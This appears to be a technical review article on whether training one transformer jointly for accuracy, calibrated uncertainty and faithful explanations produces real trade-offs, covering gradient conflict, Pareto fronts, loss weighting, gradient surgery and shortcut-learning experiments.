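# Training one transformer for accuracy, uncertainty and explanation: whether the three goals conflict

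## The three goals and what it means for them to conflict

A transformer is a type of neural network, introduced in 2017, that underlies today's language models and many programs that classify images. Developers train it by penalising wrong answers. In medicine, finance and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences, users also need to know how far to trust an answer and what it was based on. Developers can add penalties for these two goals and train a single network on all three at once. Researchers disagree about whether the extra penalties improve the network's answers, make them worse or do neither. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly due to the word "conflict", which people use for four different situations.

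A network that reads breast ultrasound scans might output three things for one scan: the label "malignant", a confidence of 80%, and a heatmap marking the area the label depended on. Existing systems come close to this. *MedFormer-UR* (Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed, 2026) tests a transformer on four kinds of medical image, including 780 breast ultrasound images labelled benign, malignant or normal. The network computes an uncertainty for each small area of the scan. It explains its label by comparing the scan with prototypes, which are learned patterns typical of each class, but it does not mark a region. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) studies heatmaps for transformers that classify breast ultrasound.

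Inside such a network, the scan first becomes a set of tokens: the network cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. (In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words.) The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention computes how strongly every token should draw on every other, and mixes their contents in those proportions. After the last layer an output head produces one number z for each class, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

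p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The largest probability usually serves as the network's confidence. The attention weights may not reliably explain its output. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers swapped in very different attention weights and got almost the same output.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. The usual task loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. If the lesion is malignant and the network gave "malignant" a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.22; at 20%, it is 1.61. The training program computes the gradient, the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. In joint training, the developer adds an uncertainty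 loss and an explanation loss to the task loss, each with its own multiplier, and the program uses the gradient of the sum.

### How each goal is measured

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on scans that the network did not see in training.

Confidence needs a different test, because nobody can check a single "80%". Calibration is the agreement between confidence and frequency over many cases: of all answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

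ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy in b − confidence in b|

Suppose a network answers 60 scans with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and answers 40 scans with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The first bin has a gap of ten points and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

A network can have a low ECE and still not be useful. In a clinic where 70% of lesions are benign, a program that ignores the scan and always outputs "benign, 70%" has an ECE of zero. Two other scores can reveal this problem. The Brier score takes the squared difference between each class's probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), adds these up and averages over scans. Lower is better. With two classes, a forecast of 80% malignant scores 0.08 if the lesion is malignant and 1.28 if it is benign. Negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy formula applied to test scans. Both are proper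 scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the two-class Brier score, if the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is 2[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]. Its derivative is 4(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q. Statisticians split the Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for telling cases apart, and the always-benign program does badly on the second part.

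The ordinary task loss already rewards calibrated confidence, but in practice this is often not enough to make a model well calibrated. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, calls softmax confidences unreliable because they are miscalibrated. Calibration can also change separately from accuracy. Sibhai and colleagues cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of their medical network by 18 to 35%, with modest gains in accuracy.

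Low confidence can also have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, even experienced radiologists may disagree about a blurred lesion edge, and more scans of the same quality would not resolve the disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when the network processes a scan of a rare tumour or one from another hospital's scanner, and more data would reduce it. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) uses a coin toss to show that the boundary between the two depends on what is measured. The best possible forecast is 50% if nobody records how the coin leaves the hand. Once someone records this, physics determines the outcome and the remaining task is to learn the physics.

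Sibhai and colleagues estimate the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. For each token, their network outputs an amount of evidence for every class, and the uncertainty is C / (C + total evidence), where C is the number of classes. With three classes and no evidence, it equals 1; with 27 units of evidence, it falls to 0.1. ECE doesn't distinguish this uncertainty from the kind caused by noise, because it is based only on the final confidence. Noise also limits accuracy. If lesions that look exactly alike are malignant 60% of the time, no network can exceed 60% accuracy on them, and 60% is also the right confidence.

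Explanations are harder to score. The explanation in the ultrasound example is an attribution, which assigns each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to the prediction. An attribution can be good in two largely unrelated ways.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the prediction. The standard tests delete the parts of the input that the explanation highlights, or keep only those parts, and run the network again. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short film review that a model rates positive with confidence 0.7. Deleting the highlighted words lowers the confidence to 0.4, and this drop of 0.3 is the comprehensiveness score. The sufficiency score compares the confidence on the whole review with the confidence on the highlighted words alone. If the explanation is faithful,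 the second should be only slightly lower. Both tests use altered inputs unlike anything in the network's training data, so part of any drop may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than the missing words.

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people consider the right reason. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measure it mainly as the share of the attribution that falls inside a region marked as relevant. An explanation can be faithful but implausible. For example, if most malignant scans in the training set carry a coloured marker in one corner, a network may learn to use the marker as a shortcut instead of detecting the tumour. A faithful heatmap would then highlight that corner.

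### Opposed gradients and real trade-offs

The four meanings of "conflict" are easier to distinguish on a plot with the error rate on the horizontal axis, the ECE on the vertical axis, and one dot for each trained network. Lower is better on both axes. *Socrates Loss* (2026) recommends this kind of plot for comparing stages of training.

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and strictly better on one. The Pareto front is the set of networks that no other network dominates. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) gives this definition for any number of losses. Suppose each network is a dot on a plot with its error on one goal on each axis. In a *real trade-off*, the front is a curve falling from upper left to lower right, and improving calibration along it always reduces accuracy. Without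 a trade-off, one dot lies below and to the left of all the others, and the front is that single dot.

*Gradient conflict* occurs at a single training step when the gradients of two losses have a negative inner product, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives this definition. Engineers have built optimisers that adjust opposing gradients before each step.

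A network with two weights, a and b, shows that gradient conflict does not imply a trade-off. Let the task loss be a² and the uncertainty loss (a + b)², and start at a = 1, b = −2, where both losses equal 1. The gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, −2), with inner product −4, so they conflict. But both losses are zero at a = b = 0, and gradient descent on their sum converges to that point. With a step size of 0.1, the first step leaves the task loss at 1 and lowers the uncertainty loss to 0.64, and the second lowers them to 0.92 and 0.46. If task loss is plotted on the horizontal axis and uncertainty loss on the vertical, the path starts straight down from (1, 1), then bends left towards the origin. The gradients conflict at every step, even though the Pareto front is a single point, the origin.

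A real trade-off between two losses always produces gradient conflict once training reaches the Pareto front, but conflict before then is not evidence of a trade-off. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) uses the standard result that some weighted average of the gradients is zero at any Pareto-optimal point. With two losses, neither at its own minimum, the gradients must therefore point in exactly opposite directions.

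Experiments on ordinary multi-task training, where one network learns several recognition tasks, are consistent with this. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) trained image classifiers on a target task together with varying sets of 2 to 20 tasks and measured gradient conflict, meaning how far the target's gradient diverged from the joint one. More conflict was associated with worse behaviour during training but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. When the target task was telling kinds of fish apart, the companion tasks with the most conflict gave the best result. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) found that the multipliers on the losses can greatly affect final performance while barely changing gradient conflict, so conflict is unlikely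 to be the cause of the differences in performance.

How often gradients conflict depends partly on how conflict is defined. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in large-scale language model training, but it counts a conflict only when a task's gradient opposes the summed gradient of all tasks. The two-weight example has no conflict under that definition. None of these experiments used uncertainty or explanation losses, so although they establish what gradient conflict implies, they don't show how common it is among the three goals.

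Whether a trade-off is real also depends on what counts as attainable. Celik and colleagues distinguish strongly conflicting goals, such as accuracy and equal treatment of groups, from weakly conflicting ones, where joint training may help. On three small image benchmarks with two tasks each, their jointly trained networks had lower error than networks trained on either task alone. On the plot, a network like this is a dot beyond the corner formed by the best separate result on each axis. This is called reinforcement, which means that joint training improves at least one goal and worsens none.

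Conflict between tasks also depends on the size of the network. Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective*, trained small networks to name two overlapping objects in one picture, and compared one joint network with two separate ones on a score that combines both error rates. For pairs of digits, the gap shrank from 0.010 to 0.001 as the network grew from 20,000 weights to 14 million, so the apparent competition between the tasks was mostly due to limited capacity. When the pictures mixed digits with clothing, a gap of 0.023 remained at the largest size. Their argument depends on each task having its own output. Accuracy and confidence usually come from the same softmax, so a larger network may not reduce the conflict between them as easily.

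### Weak recipes and misleading scores

A *recipe failure* occurs when one way of training makes a network worse at a goal, although a better way would not. Researchers easily mistake it for a trade-off. Suppose someone trains a baseline, then adds an uncertainty loss with one multiplier and the old learning rate, and gets a network with lower ECE but a higher error rate. Neither network dominates the other, so a line through the two points on a plot looks like a front. But that line reflects only the runs someone tried, and a better-tuned third run might have both lower error and lower ECE than either.

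Xin and colleagues found such a case in translation. They trained transformers to translate English into French and Romanian and varied the share of training devoted to each. On the training data, the results formed a clear trade-off front, where better French meant worse Romanian. On test data the front disappeared, because one setting, with shares near 0.3 and 0.7, was best for both languages. Several specialised optimisers ended up near equal shares and did significantly worse. English into French and Chinese showed a front on test data too, and no optimiser produced results better than that front. The team also found that searching learning rates on a coarse grid, as is common, made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. A loss of accuracy smaller than that spread is therefore weak evidence that the goals conflict, even if it recurs across seeds.

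Published fronts often have this limitation. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) plots accuracy against calibration error for snapshots of one image network, taken every tenth pass through the data, so its front covers only the stages of one training run. Cresswell collects many cases in which a method for one desirable property harms another, such as privacy methods that widen accuracy gaps between groups. Each case shows that a particular method does harm, which is weaker than showing that every method must. Dembinsky and colleagues combined four training objectives with multipliers tuned one at a time, and they warn that this may understate what the combination can do. Establishing a trade-off takes a theorem or a very thorough search, because a single better model would refute the claim.

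The last meaning is *proxy failure*, where the loss or score improves but the goal it stands for does not. The always-benign program, with its perfect ECE, is one example, and Hsia and colleagues deliberately built another. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a detector that recognises when someone has deleted the highlighted words and then sets the confidence in the original label to zero. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions on whole reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 under this scheme, more than any genuine method had scored without it. A network trained directly on such a score could in principle learn to do the same.

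Less contrived cases occur in ordinary training. Dembinsky and colleagues planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing and added losses that push the attribution onto the garment. The share of attribution on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6. A plot with plausibility on one axis would show a large improvement, but most of it would be a change in the heatmaps.

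## How three losses are combined in one transformer

A network trained on all three goals minimises a single number:

L = L_task + a · L_unc + b · L_exp

L_task is the cross-entropy on the label, L_unc is the uncertainty loss and L_exp is the explanation loss. The multipliers a and b weight the last two losses, and when both are zero the model is an ordinary classifier. The three losses act on different parts of the network, which affects how much computation they need and where their gradients can conflict.

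### Where each loss attaches

In the most common design, the tokens pass through one stack of shared layers, whose output feeds several small heads. In the ultrasound example, one head would output the label, another the uncertainty and another the heatmap. The weights inside a head receive a gradient only from that head's loss. The shared weights receive the sum ∇L_task + a·∇L_unc + b·∇L_exp, so with separate heads all gradient conflict occurs in the shared layers. Often, though, the uncertainty loss has no head of its own. If the largest softmax probability serves as the confidence, the task loss and the uncertainty loss both act on the same class scores z, so they can also conflict in the head that computes those scores.

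A heatmap head needs example heatmaps to learn from. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) point out in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that training a network to predict and explain together may require labelled explanations as well as labelled scans, and that someone still has to check the resulting explanations. One reason to check is that a separate heatmap head could learn to draw the region a radiologist would draw while the predicted label depends on something else.

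A developer can also penalise the attention weights, for example by adding a loss equal to the share of attention that falls on patches outside the lesion. The network already computes these weights to predict the label, so the penalty adds almost no computation. However, attention weights may not reliably explain the output.

The most expensive option is a penalty on input gradients. Here the attribution for pixel i is ∂z_c/∂x_i, the rate at which the score for class c changes as that pixel changes. A simple explanation loss sums the squares of these rates over the wrong pixels:

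L_exp = Σ_i m_i · (∂z_c/∂x_i)²

where m_i is 1 outside the lesion and 0 inside it. To reduce this loss, the training program needs its derivative with respect to each network weight w:

∂L_exp/∂w = 2 Σ_i m_i · (∂z_c/∂x_i) · (∂²z_c/∂w∂x_i)

The last factor is a second derivative because the loss already contains a first one. In a network with one weight and one pixel, z = w²x, the input gradient is w² and the penalty is its square, w⁴. At w = 3, the input gradient is 9 and the second derivative is 2w = 6, so the formula gives 2 × 9 × 6 = 108, which is the slope of w⁴ there.

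Training programs run one backward pass to get the input gradient, record the operations of that pass, and run a second backward pass through the record. This avoids storing the full table of second derivatives, which would have about 13 trillion entries for a transformer with 86 million weights and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass that yields gradients for all the weights takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so if a forward pass takes one unit, an ordinary training step takes three. With the penalty, the forward pass still takes one unit, the input gradient takes about one more (it needs no weight gradients), and the backward pass through both takes about four. The total is about six units, twice the compute of an ordinary step. Memory use also rises, because the program has to keep intermediate results from both the forward pass and the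 first backward pass.

### Searching for the multipliers

Setting a = b = 1 does not ensure that the three losses have equal influence, because the scale of a loss can be arbitrary. Suppose a developer feeds in pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and rescales the first layer to match. The network computes the same function, but every input gradient shrinks by a factor of 255 and the explanation loss shrinks by a factor of 65,025, so with b unchanged it contributes almost nothing to the total loss.

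The simplest remedy is grid search, which trains one network for each combination of multipliers and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If the learning rate is also tuned, only the ratios between the multipliers matter, so they can be scaled to sum to one. With steps of 0.1 and no multiplier at zero, there are 36 combinations. Trying five learning rates for each requires 180 training runs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model but is feasible for a small one.

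A grid can also be too coarse. Kirchdorfer, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Uncertainty Weighting for Multi-Task Learning*, compared eight ways of weighting losses on image benchmarks. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, they had to refine the grid to steps of 0.02 to find their best multipliers, which were 0.02 for labelling pixels and 0.98 for estimating depth. On a benchmark with 40 tasks, a grid search was infeasible, and none of about 50 random combinations beat equal multipliers.

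Someone also has to decide which network is better when one has higher accuracy and another has lower calibration error. In the translation experiments by Xin and colleagues, changing the weight given to each language in the final score reversed the ranking of three optimisers. Celik and colleagues avoid committing to one set of multipliers by drawing a new set at random for each training batch and feeding it to the later layers of the network as an extra input. After a single training run, the user can vary this input to move between trade-offs.

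Any network with the lowest possible weighted sum of losses is on the Pareto front if the multipliers are positive, because a network that dominated it would have a lower sum. Xin and colleagues add that if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), each point on the front can be reached with some choice of multipliers. Neural network losses aren't convex, so minimising a weighted sum can miss some points. Suppose only three networks are attainable, with losses (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). None dominates another. But if the multipliers sum to one, the third network's weighted sum is always 0.6, while the lower of the other two sums is at most 0.5, so no choice of multipliers selects the third network. *SIMS* (2026) describes a known remedy, the Tchebycheff method, which minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the sum. With both multipliers at 0.5, the largest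 weighted loss is 0.3 for the third network and 0.5 for the other two, so this method selects the third.

### Multipliers learned during training

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, proposed learning the multipliers along with the network. They treat each task as having a noise level σ. For a squared-error loss L₁ and a cross-entropy loss L₂, the total is approximately

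L = L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂

A noisy task gets a large σ, which lowers its weight, and the logarithms stop σ from growing without limit. With the losses held fixed, minimising over σ₁ and σ₂ gives σ₁² = L₁ and σ₂² = 2L₂, so each loss L is multiplied by 1/(2L). A loss of 0.5 is therefore multiplied by 1, and a loss of 0.05 by 10.

The method's usual name, uncertainty weighting, is misleading here because each σ is a single number for a whole task and does not vary with the input. In the ultrasound network, σ would be the same for a sharp scan and a blurred one, so a doctor could not use it to judge how far to trust a particular label. It only balances the losses, and a network trained this way can still be badly calibrated.

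Kendall and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the Cityscapes images. A network trained only on depth had an error of 0.640 pixels. Adding labelling as a second task reduced the error to 0.573 with the best fixed multipliers they tried, and to 0.533 with learned multipliers. But they trained all the fixed-multiplier networks with the same learning rate, so the comparison may understate how well fixed multipliers can work.

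Kirchdorfer and colleagues found several weaknesses in the method. The learned multipliers adapt slowly. On a benchmark of indoor scenes, they took about 100 of 400 passes through the data to recover from a poor starting value. The method can also put very large multipliers on losses already close to zero, which encourages overfitting. On CelebA, the 40-task benchmark for recognising attributes of celebrity faces, the network reached its best validation score after only 6 passes and had an average error of 9.26%, compared with 9.00% for equal multipliers. The formula also assumes that each loss corresponds to a probability model of the noise, which many losses do not. The input-gradient penalty above is probably one of these. It can also fall close to zero early in training, and the formula would then raise its multiplier steeply.

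Their alternative computes the multipliers directly from the current losses, with a softmax over 1/(L·T). The temperature T, which developers have to tune, controls how evenly the multipliers are spread. The team measured each network's average relative drop in performance compared with networks trained separately on each task. On Cityscapes with a small network, the drop was 59.9% with equal multipliers, 9.0% with Kendall's method, 4.4% with the new method and 1.9% with fixed multipliers found by search. With a larger network, the drops were 5.3%, 0.5%, 0.3% and 2.1%, so the choice of method mattered much less. All of these networks were convolutional, an older design for images, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

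### Changing the gradients

Some optimisers leave the losses alone and alter their gradients before each step. The best known, PCGrad, comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂

and likewise for g₂, using the original g₁. It then adds the results. If the gradients don't conflict, it leaves them unchanged.

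Suppose the task gradient is (1, 0) and the uncertainty gradient is (−0.5, 1). Their inner product is −0.5 and their cosine is about −0.45, so they conflict. Projection removes each gradient's component along the other. The task gradient becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), and the uncertainty gradient becomes (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The projected gradients sum to (0.8, 1.4), compared with (0.5, 1) for the original gradients.

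For a small step, the task loss falls at a rate of 0.8 instead of the plain sum's 0.5, and the uncertainty loss at 1.0 instead of 0.75. But the new vector is 44% longer than the plain sum and points only about three degrees away from it, and a higher learning rate would lengthen the plain sum's step by the same amount. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proved that gradient surgery always amounts to changing the multipliers at each step. In this example, (0.8, 1.4) is 1.5 times the task gradient plus 1.4 times the uncertainty gradient.

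Multiple-gradient descent chooses the multipliers by a different rule. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. At each step it looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. With two gradients, the share given to the first is

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

cut off at 0 and 1. In the example α is 1.75/3.25, or about 0.54, and the vector is (0.31, 0.46). Both losses then fall at exactly the same rate. The table shows how fast each loss falls per unit of distance moved, which removes the effect of step length.

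| Method | Combined gradient | Task multiplier ÷ uncertainty multiplier | Fall in task loss | Fall in uncertainty loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.5, 1) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Gradient surgery | (0.8, 1.4) | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.31, 0.46) | 1.17 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The methods differ more when one gradient is much larger than the other. With a task gradient of (10, 0) and the same uncertainty gradient, the plain sum is (9.5, 1), and a step along it raises the uncertainty loss. Surgery gives (8, 5), which lowers both losses. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does damage when one gradient also dominates and the loss surface curves sharply, but not on its own. Even here, multiplying the uncertainty loss by about 4.8 would produce a step in the same direction as surgery.

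Gradient surgery and multiple-gradient descent cannot remove a real trade-off, because they change the path that training takes but not which networks are attainable. On the Pareto front, the gradients of two competing losses point in exactly opposite directions. Suppose the task loss has gradient (1, 0) and the uncertainty loss has gradient (−2, 0). Each projection leaves (0, 0), so gradient surgery stops. Multiple-gradient descent also stops, because its combined gradient is zero. Training on the plain sum of the losses would continue, because the summed gradient is (−1, 0). It would lower the uncertainty loss and raise the task loss until the two gradients cancelled.

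As a result, these optimisers stop at the first point they reach on the Pareto front, and the developer has little control over which one it is. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) reports that repeated runs of multiple-gradient descent on a synthetic problem found solutions only in the middle of the front. Yu and colleagues note that training with gradient surgery rarely stops completely, because random variation between batches makes exactly opposite gradients unlikely in practice.

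With a third loss, surgery has to project each gradient off two others, and the result depends on the order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) observes that PCGrad needs a random order to work well, and suggests that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right. Both methods also need a separate gradient for each loss, which usually means a separate backward pass. Sener and Koltun's shortcut uses gradients at the output of the shared layers and needs only one pass. It assumes that each loss depends on the shared layers only through that output. Penalties on input gradients or on attention inside the stack break this assumption, so the shortcut doesn't apply to them directly.

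### Constraints and stages

A developer who cannot accept a meaningful drop in accuracy can turn the task loss into a constraint. If the ordinary classifier reaches a task loss of 0.30, the developer might minimise L_unc while keeping L_task at or below 0.31. A standard method adds the term λ · (L_task − 0.31) to the uncertainty loss, raising λ when the task loss is above the limit and lowering it, though never below zero, when the task loss is under the limit. Each step still minimises a weighted sum, but the developer specifies an acceptable loss instead of guessing a multiplier. A constraint can also select networks that minimise no fixed weighted sum. In the example with three networks, if the first loss must be at most 0.7, the network at (0.6, 0.6) has the lowest second loss of those allowed. In practice λ can keep oscillating, and a limit on the training loss does not guarantee accuracy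 on new scans.

*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) applies a constrained method to Llama language models with up to 8 billion weights. The goals include helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but not calibration. On the 3-billion-weight model, the method's solutions covered more of the range of trade-offs than those of any of seven alternatives, but none of the alternatives was a tuned weighted sum.

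Training in stages lets a developer apply the losses at different times. *Vision-Centric Activation and Coordination for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) adds several visual losses to a language model's main loss, typically each with a multiplier of 1. In the first stage, only the added components and the link to the image encoder learn. In the second, the language model's own weights learn too. A developer could similarly train the classifier first and add the uncertainty and explanation losses later. If the shared layers and label head stay frozen in the later stage, the new losses can neither reduce nor improve accuracy. If the shared layers stay trainable, the original trade-offs return, and the network can also lose some of what it learned in the first stage.

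### Does a plain weighted sum do as well?

Sener and Koltun argued that minimising a weighted sum of the losses makes sense only when the tasks do not compete, which they said is rare. Their method beat all the baselines in their experiments. Yu and colleagues also reported large gains, including more than 30 percentage points in training simulated robots on many tasks. Two studies from 2022 challenged these results.

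Kurin and colleagues compared the plain sum, with every multiplier at 1, to several special optimisers on three image benchmarks and a set of simulated robot tasks. They gave every method the standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping training early. No optimiser consistently beat the plain sum, even on Cityscapes, where one loss was about ten times smaller than the other. Kurin and colleagues suspect the baseline in Yu and colleagues' robot experiments was weak because the rewards of different tasks were not put on a common scale. The special optimisers were also slow. On 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while gradient surgery and multiple-gradient descent took more than a week.

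The team's explanation is that the special optimisers mainly reduce overfitting. Multiple-gradient descent, for instance, can stop at points where the summed loss is still well above its minimum, which has much the same effect as stopping early. When the team removed the other protections against overfitting, training on the plain sum overfitted sooner than training with the special optimisers, but it could match them if stopped at the right time.

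The translation experiments by Xin and colleagues are more relevant here because they used transformers. No special optimiser beat a tuned weighted sum. In most runs, the optimisers' multipliers hardly changed during training, so the optimisers behaved much like a fixed sum. Computing separate gradients cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Spending the same extra time on a transformer with four times as many layers improved translation for both languages. Kurin and colleagues found equal multipliers good enough with proper protection against overfitting, while Xin and colleagues often found other values better.

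Later tests on transformers mostly support tuning the multipliers. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer for self-driving cars to detect objects and map the surroundings. With equal multipliers, it performed 1.14% worse on average than separate networks. It was 0.95% worse with Kendall's method and 5.57% worse with multiple-gradient descent, but 0.44% better with the best of 20 searched sets of multipliers. That last network matched or slightly beat the separate ones on all three scores, which meets the definition of reinforcement. But the margins were at most half a percentage point, and choosing the best of 20 runs favours lucky results.

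Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, studied both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Specialised optimisers did well on some datasets and badly on others, and even advanced designs often relied on a grid search to set the loss multipliers. Starting from a large pretrained vision model did not solve the imbalance between tasks. This imbalance was strongly related to the lengths of the tasks' gradients, but not to the angles between them. Scaling each loss to even out the gradient lengths worked about as well as a full grid search. Yang and colleagues also found that good multipliers tend to make the gradients similar in length, and they use this to choose multipliers early in a single run. Both results suggest a developer should check the sizes of the three gradients before trying to correct their directions.

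New optimisers continue to appear, often with reported gains. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) compares its method with 12 others, including a plain sum, and reports the best average on one benchmark but third place on another. *MOON* (2026) tests a vision transformer on the 40 face attributes of CelebA. Its optimiser has an average performance drop of 6.09%, compared with 7.75% for the next best and 19.20% for multiple-gradient descent. The comparison leaves out the plain weighted sum, so it cannot show that any of these optimisers is worth using instead.

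For three losses, a tuned weighted sum is therefore the sensible baseline. *AHA* (2025), which picks out highlights in live video, uses a fixed weighted sum for similar reasons: it is stable and adds no computation to each step. However, none of these comparisons included a calibration loss or a penalty on explanations. The gradient of an input-gradient penalty involves second derivatives and may vary more during training than that of an ordinary recognition task. A multiplier that works at the start might then be wrong later, which would favour methods that adjust it during training.

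### Negative transfer

A joint network sometimes does worse than separate networks trained on the same data, which researchers call negative transfer. Kucharski, Gąska and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology*, found a severe case when predicting the texture of machined surfaces. Their networks used inputs such as the material and the filter settings to predict two measures of roughness and one of roundness, along with the standard uncertainty the laboratory had reported for each.

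The team trained six separate networks, one per quantity, and compared them with one joint network with a shared trunk and six outputs. They scored both by R², the share of a quantity's variation that the predictions account for. The separate networks averaged 0.906 and the joint network 0.469. For average roughness, R² fell from 0.982 to 0.632, and for its reported uncertainty it fell from 0.990 to 0.143. Only roundness was unaffected (0.992 separately, 0.993 jointly).

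Kucharski and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in scale and noise between the six quantities. Typical errors in the larger roughness measure were several hundred times those in roundness. But differences in scale alone should hurt roundness, whose errors contribute least to a summed loss, and instead the roughness measures got worse. The training method may explain part of the gap. The team tried only a few versions of the joint loss, the best of which raised the average R² to 0.582, and did not report a full search over multipliers or a test of gradient surgery. The networks were also small, and Ruchte and Grabocka's experiments with overlapping objects showed that competition between tasks can shrink greatly as a network grows.

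These were simple fully connected networks, not transformers, and the result is weak evidence on whether accuracy and calibration conflict. The "uncertainties" they learned to predict were figures from laboratory records, not estimates of how reliable the networks' predictions were. To estimate that reliability, the team relied mainly on a correction after training, which widens or narrows each prediction interval according to the errors on a separate set of data. For the larger roughness measure, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained only 30% before the correction and 90% after it. The correction did not change the predictions themselves.

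## Three views: the goals support one another, compete, or are best pursued separately

Some researchers think developers should add confidence estimates and explanations only after training, as Kucharski and colleagues did with their correction. Others expect joint training to make the classifier more accurate, and a third group expects it to reduce its accuracy.

### The case for mutual support

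Supporters of joint training point out that many different networks can fit the same training data, so the task loss alone may not select a good one. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) showed this with two classes of 5-by-5-pixel images. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could classify every image from the corners alone or from the top-middle pixels alone, but in repeated runs it always learned to use the corners. When the researchers penalised its sensitivity to the corners, it learned to use the top-middle pixels.

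An explanation loss can act as a regulariser, which is an added loss that steers training towards some solutions and away from others. It is useful only if the explanation is faithful, because otherwise training could change the explanation without changing what the network depends on. Someone also has to know which parts of the input should not matter, and this knowledge must still be correct where the network is used. If these conditions hold, a network that is right for the right reasons should make fewer errors when a shortcut stops working.

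The main test used pictures of handwritten digits. Each training picture had a small grey square in one corner, and the square's shade corresponded to the digit. In the test pictures the shade was random. A network trained with the task loss alone got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When Ross and colleagues also penalised the input gradients inside the square, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same kind of network reached on pictures without squares.

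The team could not use accuracy on held-out training pictures to choose the multiplier, because those pictures contained the same shortcut. It instead suggests raising the multiplier until the task loss and the explanation loss are about equal. A multiplier that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but much larger values reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

The penalty could also reduce the amount of data needed. On the small coloured images, penalising every pixel except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. But penalising the corners lowered accuracy when there were few examples, possibly because the top-row rule is harder to learn. The networks were small and fully connected, and the team planted the shortcuts, so the experiments show that the mechanism can work, but not how often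 it matters for transformers on real data.

The same reasoning applies to confidence. A network that detects tumours from a coloured marker will be confident about any scan with a marker, while one that relies on the lesion itself should become less confident when the lesion is hard to see. If the digit network's average confidence on the test pictures had stayed at 99% while its accuracy fell to 55%, its ECE would have been at least 0.44. Ross and colleagues did not measure calibration, so this part of the argument was an untested prediction.

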